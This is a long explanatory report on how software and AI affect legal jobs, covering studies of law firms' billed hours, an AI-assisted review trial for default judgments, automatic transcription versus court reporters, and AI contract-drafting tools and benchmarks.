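In March 2011 the *New York Times* published John Markoff's article "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software." Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011) quotes its main comparison. In 1978, television studios in an antitrust case spent more than $2.2 million examining six million documents, while in January 2011 a California company helped analyze 1.5 million for less than $100,000. The cost per document had fallen from about 37 cents to under 7, without adjusting for inflation. Recht's *Lawyers Face Displacement By Computers At Fraction Of Cost* (2011) reposted the article's boldest estimate, that one lawyer would be enough for work that once took 500 and that newer software could halve the number again.

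Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, doubted that software had much to do with the weak job market for young lawyers. He blamed the recession first, and then law schools for recruiting too many students. He added that cheaper review might greatly increase the number of lawsuits.

The American Bar Association (ABA), the profession's national organization, counts active lawyers from state records. Its total grew about 10% in thirteen years, from 1,245,205 in the 2012 survey to 1.37 million in 2025. The first figure comes from the ABA Journal's *Lawyer population is up 6.6% in 10 years* (2022) and the second from its *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020* (2025).

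The number of lawyers rose 15.2% in the ten years to the end of 2017 (ABA Journal, *Lawyer population 15% higher than 10 years ago, new ABA data shows*), but only 5.6% in the ten years to 2025. The figures are too rough to tie that slowdown to software. States sometimes change how they count, and the ABA revised its 2024 total from 1,322,649 (ABA, 2024) to 1.35 million a year later, a bigger change than the increase it then reported for 2025.

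A headcount is also a poor measure of document review work, because someone who loses a salaried job at a firm and takes temporary work labeling files is still an active lawyer. According to Remus and Levy, this kind of shift began before predictive coding spread. By 2004 clients could hire contract lawyers, who work by the project, for much less than a firm charged for its associates. In 2009, during a recession and three years before the *Moore* ruling, the largest US firms laid off 5,259 lawyers, about 4% of their total. Predictive coding later replaced contract lawyers in some parts of document review, but people in the industry told Remus and Levy that the volume of files had grown enough to keep employment steady.

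### What law firms' bills show

Remus, a law professor, and Levy, an economist, thought the predictions of mass job loss lacked data on how much time lawyers spent on work that software could do. They obtained invoices from 2012 to early 2015 from Sky Analytics, which checks law firms' bills for corporate clients. The 2014 invoices alone came to $2.31 billion. Lawyers record their time under 114 standard codes, which Remus and Levy combined into 13 tasks. They then interviewed lawyers, software developers and computer scientists and judged whether automation would have a strong, moderate or light effect on each task.

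Their test was whether a task has enough structure for a program to follow or learn. Labeling files for a lawsuit passes, because one pattern applies to the whole collection. Checking a company's contracts before a merger passes only in part, because a program could find the clauses it had learned to look for but not an unexpected one that might break a law.

The table gives their figures for firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. The last column multiplies each group's share of hours by the cut in time they assumed.

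| Effect | Tasks, with share of billed hours | Group's share | Assumed cut in time | Hours lost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Document review in lawsuits and investigations 4.1% | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5 |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy 28.5%; drafting contracts, wills and similar documents 5.0%; case administration 3.7%; checking documents before a deal 2.0%; legal research 0.5% | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5 |
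| Light | Court appearances and preparation 13.9%; legal writing, such as briefs 11.4%; advising clients 9.3%; investigating facts 9.2%; other communication 8.8%; negotiation 3.0%; managing files 0.4% | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8 |

The last column adds up to about 13.8 hours in 100. Remus and Levy, who used the 2014 hours, report a loss of 13%. Because law firms adopt technology slowly, Remus and Levy spread the loss over five years, or about 2.5% a year. They considered this effect substantial, since output per hour in US business had been growing by less than 1.5% a year, but far too small to end the profession.

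Document review, the task that caused the alarm in 2011, accounts for only a quarter of the estimated loss of lawyers' hours. Cutting the time spent on it by 85% would reduce these firms' total hours by no more than 3.5%, because their lawyers no longer did much of it. Software is a less likely explanation for this low share, since review already took only about 6% of billed time in 2012, when courts had just begun to approve predictive coding. Remus and Levy think it is more likely that clients had already sent the work to contract lawyers and cheaper outside companies.

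The estimated loss of hours affects partners as well as beginners. Lawyers in their first two years spent 8.5% of their hours on document review, against 1.1% for partners, but they also spent twice as large a share as partners on investigating facts, which Remus and Levy considered hard to automate. Applying the same three cuts to each group's hours gives a loss of about 17% for the newest associates and 12% for partners.

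The weakest part of the estimate is the size of the cuts, because none of them comes from measurements of lawyers. The 85% is a deliberately high guess. The 19% comes from a bank department that handled problem checks. Its staff fell from 650 to 470, or 28%, after it began using digital images and reorganized the work, and Remus and Levy attributed two-thirds of that fall to the images. The 5% comes from a study of 42 medical practices that adopted electronic records. More than half of the estimated loss of lawyers' hours depends on the bank's figure.

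The invoices also leave out solo practitioners, who made up about 40% of lawyers, and contract lawyers, whose jobs predictive coding threatened most. The invoices' task labels are unreliable too. One law firm's research director told Remus and Levy that clients dislike large bills for research, so firms may record those hours as "legal analysis and strategy." That would help explain why research takes up only half a percent of the hours, and would mean that an unknown part of the largest category is work that software can speed up.

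### Which of the hard tasks AI now does

Legal writing is the task that has most clearly moved out of the light group. Remus and Levy put it there in 2017 because a brief depends on precedent, and a lawyer can present the same past case to support either of two opposing arguments. They called this impossible to model for a computer. Language models now routinely write such arguments, with errors that someone has to catch. Legal writing took 11.4% of lawyers' hours in the largest firms and 17.7% in the smaller ones.

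If AI cut the time spent on legal writing by half instead of 5%, the estimated loss for the largest firms would rise from 13.8% to about 19%. If it also cut the time spent on legal analysis and strategy by 40%, partly because that category includes some research, the loss would reach about 25%. Both cuts are assumptions, chosen to show which numbers affect the estimate. The shares of lawyers' hours are more than ten years old and may have changed.

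Other tasks in the light group have changed less. Remus and Levy gave three reasons why advice would stay with lawyers. First, prediction software covered only courts, while lawyers must also predict how an opponent or a government agency will react. Second, clients want a person's judgment and assurance, sometimes so that they can later defend themselves by showing that they followed a lawyer's advice. Third, an adviser has to understand what the client wants and occasionally talk the client out of it. Better models weaken the first reason and perhaps the third. The second depends on who gives the advice, so a company that wants to show it followed a lawyer's advice will still need a lawyer. The rules against unlicensed practice are strictest in court, regardless of how well a program could argue.

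### From hours saved to jobs

Remus and Levy's method works for any set of tasks, but it lacks a term for the time people spend checking AI output. With that included, the share of hours saved is

S = h₁f₁ + h₂f₂ + … − c

where *h* is each task's share of total hours, *f* is the fraction of that task's time that AI saves before anyone checks the result, and *c* is the added checking, as a share of the original hours. The shares in this example are invented.

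| Task | Hours per 100 | Time saved | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Research and drafting | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Analysis and advice | 35 | 10% | 3.5 |
| Court, negotiation and meetings | 25 | 0% | 0 |
| Added checking | | | −6.5 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **20** |

The firm now does the same work in 80 hours. If checking took 15 hours instead of 6.5, the saving would fall to 11.5 hours.

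With the 20% saving, the firm needs 25% more work to keep its total hours at 100, since 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25. In general, as in the demand calculation for the BLS forecast, the required growth is S ÷ (1 − S):

| Hours saved | Extra work needed to keep hours constant |
|---|---|
| 13% (Remus and Levy's estimate) | 15% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 85% (their figure for document review) | 567% |

The growth in work needed to offset savings in lawyers' hours rises steeply as the savings increase. To offset Remus and Levy's 13% saving, spread over five years, work would have to grow by about 2.8% a year. But between 2007 and 2013, before their study, the inflation-adjusted value of US legal services fell by 0.6% a year.

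With an 85% saving in time, document review needed nearly seven times as many files to keep the same number of people busy. People in the industry described that kind of growth, which happened because computers produce emails so easily and a company in a lawsuit must search them. Few other legal tasks have such a supply of material. Cheaper wills or contracts create more work only if more people decide to buy them. Many more people may need legal help, as Remus and Levy cite estimates that more than three-quarters of civil legal needs go unmet, but many of them could not pay even a reduced fee. The growth in document review is therefore weak evidence that demand will make up for the work AI takes over elsewhere in law.

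### A trial of AI help with default judgments

Remus and Levy had to take their figures for time savings from banks and clinics. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) measured a time saving directly in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling for the side that sued because the other side never responded. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond, and the county court reviews up to 30,000 requests for such judgments a year. Its staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% should have been denied outright, 10% should have ended in a smaller award and 32% needed corrections first.

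Worledge and colleagues' tool runs on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages in the case file, copies out quotes and tables, and confirms that they appear in the file before recommending "satisfied" or "not satisfied," with links to the evidence. Remus and Levy noted that predictive coding was too expensive for small cases because lawyers had to label a large sample in every new case. Worledge and colleagues wrote their tool's instructions once, refined them on 20 cases and could then use the tool on any similar file.

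The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and assigned them at random to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case, and judged seven requirements in each. The comparison covers 204 case reviews with the tool and 204 without.

Students with the tool spent 25.9% less time on the average requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. The tool helped most when the answer was a fact somewhere in a long file. When students checked whether the last payment date was proven and recent enough to allow a lawsuit, accuracy rose from 78% to 88% and time fell by 34%. Tracing who had owned the debt takes more reasoning, and the 18% time saving on that task was not statistically significant.

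The students caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that students without it had avoided. The tool alone was right on about 93% of requirements, and students using it scored about one percentage point higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This weakens the argument that lawyers will keep their work because someone has to check the tool's output. If a person's check barely improves the result, the remaining reason to keep lawyers is the principle that a person should be responsible for a court's decision. Better models won't strengthen that principle, but it may well be enough to keep staff attorneys in their jobs.

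The 26% saving is also much smaller than the 85% that Remus and Levy assumed for document review, though both jobs consist of finding facts in files. The main difference is that courts let lawyers in a lawsuit leave most documents unread as long as the overall result is good. In the trial, as in the court, a person still had to decide every requirement in every case. Better software would shorten each decision, but reducing the number of decisions would require a change in the rules.

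The result may not carry over to the court, because the students were new to the task, had more than twice as long per case as court staff, and worked from a checklist that the court doesn't use in the same form. The sample also contained few serious defects, and a single session cannot show whether people grow careless after months with the tool. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

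If the 26% saving did hold at the court, it would free about a quarter of one full-time job, since 30,000 cases at four minutes each take 2,000 hours a year. The court might not cut those hours at all, because several of its judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on evidence, which would make each review take longer. Remus and Levy assumed that lawyers would use technology to do the same work in less time, but an overloaded court could use it to review cases properly.

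## Court reporting and automatic transcription

Court reporters mainly produce transcripts of what people say, and speech-recognition software can now draft a transcript in minutes. No other legal occupation has a central task that software comes so close to doing on its own. State laws protect court reporters more directly than they protect paralegals, but in the second half of 2026 the highest courts of California and Texas each removed part of that protection.

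### How reporters make the official record

When a reporter types on a stenotype machine, software translates the key combinations into English, and the reporter can send the text to the judge and lawyers as people speak. Afterward the reporter corrects the draft, checks the spelling of names and technical terms, and files the transcript with the court.

Voice writers are court reporters who dictate into a steno mask. Speech-recognition software usually turns their dictation into text, so some reporters have relied on that technology for years. It works well for them because it has to handle only one trained voice, close to the microphone. Voice writers made up 48% of the reporters whom California courts hired between January 2023 and March 2026, according to the Judicial Branch of California's *Shortage of Court Reporters in California*.

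With digital recording, nobody has to write down the words during the hearing. Someone types a transcript later, often only if a party orders one. Stenotype reporters and voice writers have to attend all of every hearing, including the many whose record nobody will ever read.

Reporters also do things in the room that a recorder can't. If the contractor in the bakery dispute points at a photograph and says "that one was already cracked" while a lawyer objects, a recorder picks up two voices at once. The reporter can stop them, ask the contractor to repeat the answer, and put the right name next to each remark. If the judge or a lawyer later asks to hear the answer again, the reporter reads it back. Reporters also log and store exhibits, according to O*NET.

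Finally, the reporter certifies the transcript. In federal civil cases, Rule 30 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the officer at a deposition, usually the court reporter, to certify in writing that the witness took the oath and that the record is accurate. If someone later disputes a line, the court can ask the person who certified it.

### How researchers count errors

Researchers usually judge transcription software by its word error rate. They compare the program's transcript with one that people have prepared carefully, and compute

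WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

where *S* is the number of words the program replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words in the careful transcript.

Suppose the contractor testifies, "I told the owner I did not seal the vents because the rain had already started." That is 16 words. Here are two invented transcripts:

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
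|---|---|---|
| "I told the owner that I didn't seal the vents because rain had already started." | Adds "that," replaces "did" with "didn't," omits "not" and "the" | 4 ÷ 16 = 25% |
| "I told the owner I did seal the vents because the rain had already started." | Omits "not" | 1 ÷ 16 = 6% |

The transcript with a 25% error rate keeps the meaning, but it isn't good enough for an official record, which should have the exact words. The transcript with a 6% error rate turns an admission into a defense, and it reads so naturally that a lawyer skimming it has no reason to stop and check.

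Automatic transcription can reverse a speaker's meaning. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) recorded a speaker who said "I did look at that", which the program transcribed as "I didn't look at that."

### Error rates on courtroom and similar audio

Harrington and colleagues note that in 2005 the best speech-recognition programs got 20–30% of words wrong. The best system on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of such programs, now gets about 2% wrong when people read aloud and 5–12% when they speak spontaneously, as they mostly do in court.

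Three tests from 2026 come closer to court conditions. Harrington and colleagues tested transcription of regional accents. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) describes a trial on recordings from Irish courthouses. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) used police body-camera audio.

| Audio | Software | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings from courthouses across Ireland | The Irish Courts Service's assistant | 2.2% |
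| Young men with regional English accents, one speaker at a time, in a quiet room | CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper | about 10% |
| Police body cameras, with noise and people talking over one another | WhisperX | 32.4% |

The Irish result is the most relevant because it comes from real hearings. The Courts Service feared that accents and local expressions would confuse the program, but poor sound was a much bigger problem. The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Staff found 585 errors in "more than 30,000" words, which would be under 2%, so the service may have counted the words differently. An average across courthouses also doesn't show how accurate the program is in the room with the worst sound, where a litigant would most want to know.

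Harrington and colleagues found 1,341 errors in five-minute extracts from 13 speakers. Their 10% may be too low as a word error rate, because they counted "some of us" in place of "summer's" as one error where the standard method counts three. It may also be too high for the best current software, since CrisperWhisper dates from 2024. The program had particular trouble with names. It got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13, although both are large cities. Testimony is full of names, often of less well-known people and streets.

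The body-camera figure is based on only 484 words, and courtrooms have better microphones than a camera worn by a moving police officer. But it does show how badly software can transcribe people who interrupt one another, as lawyers and witnesses sometimes do. A reporter in the room can tell them to speak one at a time.

Software also behaves differently from a reporter when speech is unintelligible. In the accent study, the program supplied words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers considered unintelligible and skipped the rest without marking a gap. Elsewhere it dropped eleven seconds of clear speech, about 50 words, and wrote one fifteen-word remark twice. The charity JUSTICE has warned that some transcription tools used by social workers fill silences or bad audio with invented text, and that some then delete the recording, so nobody can check disputed wording against the audio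 (Hilborne, 2026, *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*).

Courts and government agencies usually answer these worries by promising that a person will check the transcript, but errors can be hard to spot. When Harrington and colleagues' program replaced words, 26.5% of the replacements changed the meaning but made sense in context and sounded like what the person had said. In a pilot study by Harrington and another researcher, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns, even though the audio was good. Harrington and her coauthors missed errors in their own first rounds of checking, despite extensive phonetic training. They suspect that someone who has just read a phrase tends to hear it in the recording, an effect called priming. If Irish staff checked the machine's text in the same way, the 2.2% is probably a little too low.

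None of these tests had a certified reporter transcribe the same audio, so they can't show how many errors a court would add or avoid by switching to software.

### Where the law requires a certified reporter

Court rules must specify who may record proceedings and who may transcribe them. Many states require reporters who work in legal settings to hold a license or professional certification, according to BLS. But these requirements don't always mean that a court must use a reporter.

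| Proceeding | Rule or practice in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| US federal courts and many state courts | Courts commonly use audio recordings to make the official record |
| California: minor offenses and smaller civil cases | The court may record if no reporter is available |
| California: family, probate and larger civil cases | A certified reporter makes the record, but the court must record the hearing if no reporter is available and a litigant can't afford one |
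| Texas: depositions | A lawyer may record the deposition and choose any reliable way of producing the transcript |
| England and Wales: Crown Court, which tries serious crimes | Contractors produce the transcripts |

A California statute allows electronic recording only in minor criminal and smaller civil cases, and only when no reporter is available. On August 10, 2026, the California Supreme Court unanimously held in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court* that courts must still give litigants who can't afford a private reporter a word-for-word record, by electronic recording if necessary. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero wrote that a reporter is not technically necessary for a reliable record, because audio recording has been possible for decades. According to *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026), a post on the appellate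 law firm blog At the Lectern, the court relied on its common-law powers instead of the constitution and warned the legislature against undoing the decision.

That ruling concerns how words are captured, whereas the Supreme Court of Texas' ruling in *In re Patrick Hughey* (2026) concerns the transcript. Patrick Hughey had sued his former employer, Reddico Construction, for wrongful termination. His lawyer questioned a Reddico representative over Zoom and sent the video to Skribe.ai, which produces transcripts using speech-recognition software and a human transcriptionist who is not a certified reporter. Reddico objected, citing a Texas statute that requires a certified reporter to report "all depositions." The trial court struck the transcript and barred Hughey from taking three more depositions that way.

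On December 4, 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas disagreed, holding that when a lawyer records a deposition without a stenographer, Texas law neither requires nor forbids any particular way of making the transcript. A party who thinks the transcript is wrong can ask the judge to have a certified reporter redo it, but must show that the transcript or the method is unreliable, and the use of software alone is not enough. Lawyers who intentionally or recklessly use a materially wrong transcript risk severe sanctions. Reddico had never questioned the transcript's accuracy, and the court did not decide whether Skribe's method is reliable.

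The case also shows how a lawyer can split up a reporter's job. A notary swore in the witness, Zoom recorded the testimony, and software and an uncertified worker produced the text. The witness then read it, made corrections and vouched for its accuracy. This weakens, for reporters, the argument that jobs survive because their tasks are hard to separate. Reporters' remaining protection in Texas depends on the other side, which can still bring its own stenographer, as Reddico could have done.

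The ruling covers depositions, where most of the freelance work is. According to BLS, 26% of court reporters and captioners are self-employed, and many reporters freelance for law firms and companies that need depositions. Freelancers charge by the hour and often by the page for extra copies, so they lose both kinds of income when a lawyer chooses software.

### What courts have learned from trials

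Most trials so far have tested automatic transcripts as working notes, and their organisers have reported time savings more often than errors. In England, the Ministry of Justice built a tool called Justice Transcribe and tried it with immigration judges. The ministry's Justice AI Unit reports that judges took fewer notes during hearings and prepared decisions faster. Probation officers use the same tool for their meetings, and Scottish Legal News reports a National Audit Office estimate that it could save them 450,000 hours a year. Harrington and colleagues point out that the ministry's regular data on those meetings include no measure of accuracy.

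In April 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe could meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts. Victims of crime now pay hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds for a transcript, according to the ministry's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*. From spring 2027 they will be able to get the judge's sentencing remarks free. Ministers have accepted that the courts will need safeguards to find and correct errors, and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants courts to keep the audio, according to New Law Journal. Separately from the study, a Crown Court judge let six barristers record proceedings in September 2026 instead of taking notes by hand, according to Rose (2026), *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings*.

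Ireland's Courts Service spent €170,000 on its audio assistant, which helps judges and staff search long recordings, so they can find one exchange in a five-hour hearing without listening to all of it. The Irish Examiner reports that the service rejected several other AI projects after testing, including a tool for judges, and calls the audio assistant its most successful. The software gets about 98 words in 100 right, but the service tells users not to rely on the text without checking it against the audio, and says the assistant won't replace the outside companies that make transcripts.

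The largest savings come from the weakest source, the software vendor VIDIZMO. It cites a Philippine Supreme Court pilot that ran in 42 courts from July 2023 to September 2024, with hearings that mixed Tagalog and English. Transcription took half as long on average, and accuracy rose from 70% to as high as 95%. If accuracy means the share of words transcribed correctly, even the best result left one word in twenty wrong.

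### The dispute over the shortage of reporters

California has the most detailed figures on the shortage. From April 2023 to March 2026, its courts held about 4.2 million family, probate and larger civil hearings, and 71% of them left no word-for-word record. Large courts are affected too. In Los Angeles County, 332,000 hearings in one year had neither a reporter nor a recording, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No transcript, no appeal* (2024).

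The Judicial Branch of California gives these figures for the people who make the record:

| California court reporters | Number |
|---|---|
| Reporters employed by the courts, 2026 | 1,101 |
| Additional full-time reporters the courts say they need | 458 |
| Hired, January 2023 to March 2026 (full-time equivalent) | 381.8 |
| Left, same period (full-time equivalent) | 366.3 |
| New licenses statewide, fiscal year 2024–25 | 176 |
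| Share of active licenses at least 30 years old | 48.1% |

The courts gained about 15 reporters in more than three years. They would need almost a century to fill the gap at that average pace, although hiring improved in 2025. New reporters usually spend three to four years in school, and 53% of candidates in the last three state exams passed the dictation test. The state now recognizes 8 training programs, down from 17 in 2010.

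These numbers come from the courts, which are a party to the dispute. The 458 comes from multiplying the number of judges needed for each type of case by a fixed ratio, not from counting vacancies. Courts also have a financial reason to prefer recording. The median court reporter costs them about $205,000 a year in salary and benefits, and reporters earn 51% more than other court employees who aren't managers. Los Angeles offers signing bonuses of up to $50,000.

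Litigants without a transcript lose the most because they can rarely win an appeal. An appeal court generally decides whether the trial judge made a mistake by reading what happened. People who can afford it hire a private reporter. In a survey of 49 lawyers, the average price was $2,580 a day for a deposition and $3,300 for a trial. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2024 that legal aid lawyers regularly saw the problem of missing transcripts in domestic violence cases. The Family Violence Appellate Project and Bay Area Legal Aid brought the case that the California Supreme Court decided in August.

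Reporters' unions objected to the ruling, arguing that recordings are worse than transcripts made by people, according to KALW's *California Supreme Court rules that courts must allow electronic recordings of hearings* (2026). They may be right, but most of the hearings at issue had no reporter, and Guerrero answered that a recording is "better than no record at all." The unions' stronger argument is that a court with recording equipment in every room has less reason to pay a $50,000 bonus to fill a reporter's job.

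The National Court Reporters Association backs the Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026, a bill in Congress that would set up a task force to study the accuracy, privacy and civil-liberties implications of speech recognition in court. Its magazine, The JCR (2026), reports that the association trained more than 70 members to lobby for the bill. The task force would have 18 months to report, according to The Tate Record. The bill would not itself require courts to use reporters, but courts might well put off buying software until the task force had finished.

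Transcription companies and courts compete for the same reporters. A court reporter who costs $205,000 a year costs roughly $900 per working day. That is about a third of what companies charge lawyers for a day of deposition work, though it isn't known how much of that price reaches the reporter. The companies therefore gain from any rule that lets them sell transcripts without finding a certified reporter. Several of the large ones, including Veritext and Esquire, filed briefs or letters in the Texas case, as did the reporters' associations. If software takes over depositions, some of the freelancers who lose that work may take jobs in courthouses, which would ease the shortage there. California's ban on recording would then matter less to litigants, but reporters would have more reason to want the protection it gives them.

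### The job outlook

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of court reporters and simultaneous captioners would stay at 17,700 from 2024 to 2034, with about 1,700 openings a year as people retire or change occupation. It expects technology to make transcription more efficient but says courts will still need reporters to review and edit digitally produced documents. It also says state and local budgets may affect hiring.

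The flat total may hide a decline among court reporters because it also counts captioners, who produce live text for television and for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. BLS expects an aging population to increase demand for some of the captioners' work. Median pay for the combined occupation rose about 8%, from $67,310 in May 2024 to $72,420 a year later, as one would expect in a shortage.

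As with lawyers, the need for human review doesn't determine how many people will be needed. According to Harrington and colleagues, typing a transcript by hand often takes four to ten times as long as the recording. Checking a machine's draft properly means listening to the whole recording at least once. For a five-hour hearing, checking takes at least five hours, compared with 20 to 50 hours of typing. This saves a lot of time compared with typing from a recording, but little compared with using a stenotype reporter, who spends the same five hours in the room and leaves with a nearly finished draft.

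The bigger saving comes from not having to check most hearings at all. California's courts hold about a million family, probate and larger civil hearings a year without a record. Suppose the courts recorded all of them, each lasted an hour, and parties ordered transcripts of 2%. The last two figures are invented, but they give a sense of scale. The transcripts would cover about 20,000 hours of audio:

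| Method | Hours of work a year | Full-time jobs (2,000 hours each) |
|---|---|---|
| A person types from the recording | 80,000–200,000 | 40–100 |
| Software drafts, and a person spends two hours checking each hour of audio | 40,000 | 20 |

Both totals are far below the 458 extra reporters the courts say they need, although that number also covers other kinds of cases. Most of the reduction comes from recorders, which courts could have installed decades ago. Speech recognition then removes much of the typing that recording still requires. For most of this time, a statute kept reporters in California's civil courtrooms, although machines good enough to make the record already existed.

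Court reporting is probably the legal occupation most exposed to AI, judged by its tasks. Capturing speech and producing a transcript are among the most important, and software already does both, with errors that a careful person can reduce but not eliminate. Software does badly at some other tasks that affect accuracy, such as stopping two people from talking at once, but a judge or a lawyer could do some of these. Paralegals could still lose more jobs sooner, even though their work is much more varied, because they have no license to protect them.

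The shortage protects working reporters for now. A recorder in a courtroom that had no reporter puts nobody out of work, and courts that can't fill their vacancies have little reason to dismiss the reporters they have. The shortage protects prospective reporters less. Nearly half of California's licenses are at least 30 years old, so courts could replace retiring reporters with recorders without laying anyone off. A student who starts a three- or four-year course now would look for a first job around 2030, and the Texas ruling suggests how much the rules could change before then.

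## Contract drafting and negotiation

A transcript has one correct wording, but two good lawyers can write quite different contracts for the same deal. The law leaves room for this because a valid contract needs only an offer, an acceptance and an exchange of value, as Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) point out in *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*. They write for Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms and companies' legal departments.

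O*NET counts preparing contracts, wills and leases as one task, so raters give it one exposure score. But a contract goes through several stages, and lawyers do different work at each.

### Two contracts from one deal

Suppose the bakery has grown to twelve shops and a supermarket chain wants to buy it. Before the owner shows the chain any accounts, the two companies sign a confidentiality agreement. Months later they sign a purchase agreement.

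| Stage | Confidentiality agreement | Purchase of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A short email: who will share what, and for how long | Several meetings about price, timing and what would make the client walk away |
| Model document | The company's own template | The agreement from the law firm's most similar past deal |
| Drafting | Fill in names, dates and purpose | Write up the price, the seller's promises about the business, and who pays if one proves false |
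| Marking up the other side's version | Change a few clauses | Several rounds of changes to a long agreement and its attachments |
| Negotiation | A few emails | Weeks of drafts and calls |
| Signing | Often the same day | Sometimes months before the money moves, because regulators or customers must consent |

Most of the confidentiality agreement is standard. Grupen and colleagues place such agreements, at about five pages, among the simplest contracts, and loan contracts of a hundred pages or more at the other end of the range. But even a simple agreement should reflect the client's aims. If the supermarket bakes its own bread, the owner would be giving recipes and supplier prices to a competitor. The owner may want to withhold those until the sale is nearly certain, and to bar the chain from hiring the head baker if the sale falls through. Someone has to ask the owner about these concerns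 before the terms can be added to the template.

*Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) describes how a term sheet of a few pages becomes a final agreement that can run to hundreds. The buyer and seller first agree on the price and a few other points in the term sheet. The seller then puts its contracts, tax records and other papers, often thousands of documents, into an online folder called a data room. The buyer's lawyers read these files for risks, a step called due diligence, and report what they find in a memo. Their findings shape most of what the lawyers add to the term sheet in the final agreement.

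Suppose a supermarket is buying a bakery and finds that a hotel group, which buys a third of the bakery's bread, may cancel its contract if the bakery changes hands. The supermarket can offer less money, refuse to complete the purchase until the hotel group consents, or make the owner promise to cover the loss if the group leaves. If the supermarket only wants the bakery's shops, it might do nothing. An owner with two other bidders can reject all of these demands. The wording for each outcome is fairly standard, and a lawyer can copy it from a past deal. The choice between them depends on what the client wants and how much bargaining power it has.

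### Starting from an earlier document

Lawyers usually base new contracts on earlier documents. In interviews for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, 17 of 22 legal professionals said they compare their writing with earlier related documents often or very often. Thirteen described working from templates, from their employer's collection of past documents, or from the nearest similar document if nothing matched. One knew from habit how far to scroll to reach the indemnification clause, which sets out who covers whose losses. The researchers also showed participants a writing tool built for academics, which blocks copying and pasting to prevent plagiarism. Two thought it was a poor fit for legal work, where people routinely borrow one another's wording.

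The alternative to AI drafting is therefore copying, which is already fast. If a lawyer can fill in a confidentiality template in ten minutes, AI saves at most ten minutes, minus the time spent checking the result. One participant said AI drafts could be so inexact that fixing them took as long as writing by hand. AI may help more with the weaknesses of copying. Two participants worried that a template can keep a lawyer from noticing what it leaves out, and another said that reused wording makes documents hard to compare.

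### What contract tools do

The simplest tools find clauses from a firm's past contracts. They turn each clause into a list of numbers, so that clauses with similar meanings get similar lists. When a lawyer starts writing an indemnification clause, the tool shows the past clauses with the closest lists beside the draft. A firm that gives the tool its own files gains the most, because most contracts are private and a general chatbot was not trained on them.

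Other tools compare an incoming contract with a playbook, a company's internal rules on which terms it accepts, negotiates or refuses. Here is part of an invented playbook for confidentiality agreements:

| Clause | Preferred | Acceptable | Ask the head of legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the secrecy lasts | 2 years | Up to 5 years | Longer than 5 years |
| Whose courts decide disputes | Our state | The other side's state | Another country |
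| Ban on hiring the other side's staff | None | 1 year, senior staff only | Anything broader |

Harvey's *Rebuilding Playbook Review as a Multi-Agent System* describes how legal departments negotiate contracts. Someone goes through the contract clause by clause, marking changes and comments, which lawyers call redlining, and sends it back until both sides agree. A tool does this by splitting the contract into clauses, matching each to a rule, deciding which column the clause falls in, and writing a replacement as a tracked change that a lawyer can accept or reject. If the other side asks for seven years of secrecy, the tool might propose five and flag the clause.

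Lawyers settle the difficult questions once, when they write the playbook, and the company then applies their answers to hundreds of contracts. This suits confidentiality agreements much better than one-off deals such as the sale of a bakery. Harvey says its newer review agents also learn from a team's past contracts and unwritten judgments, so that each review improves the next.

Agents get an instruction and a folder of files and decide what to do next. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, recorded six kinds of action: reading a file, searching the folder, running code, writing, checking a draft and editing it. Agents that corrected their drafts after checking them scored 1.5 percentage points higher than others, and those that never reviewed their drafts scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best model at the time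 scored only 7.1%, but they may arise because stronger models are more likely to check their work. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes systems that divide the job among several agents, with one drafting, another validating and a third checking compliance with the rules.

Data rooms are difficult for agents because of their size. Harvey built an artificial one for a company sale, with more than 3,500 documents totalling about 45 million tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Pereyra, no current agent can process that much text at once. Agents compress what they have read and lose details, and they tend to search for keywords when they should read everything. Unlike a lawyer reviewing files for a lawsuit, a buyer can't safely leave most of the documents unread, because missing one contract could mean overpaying for the company.

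### Scores of late-2026 models

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark is the main current test of AI doing legal work from start to finish. Grupen and colleagues' *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026) explains that each task consists of an instruction, a client's files and a document to produce, much as a partner would assign work to an associate. One published task is to read the contracts in a data room and report which ones the other party could cancel or block after a sale. Legal experts wrote criteria for each task, and the agent passes only if its document meets all of them.

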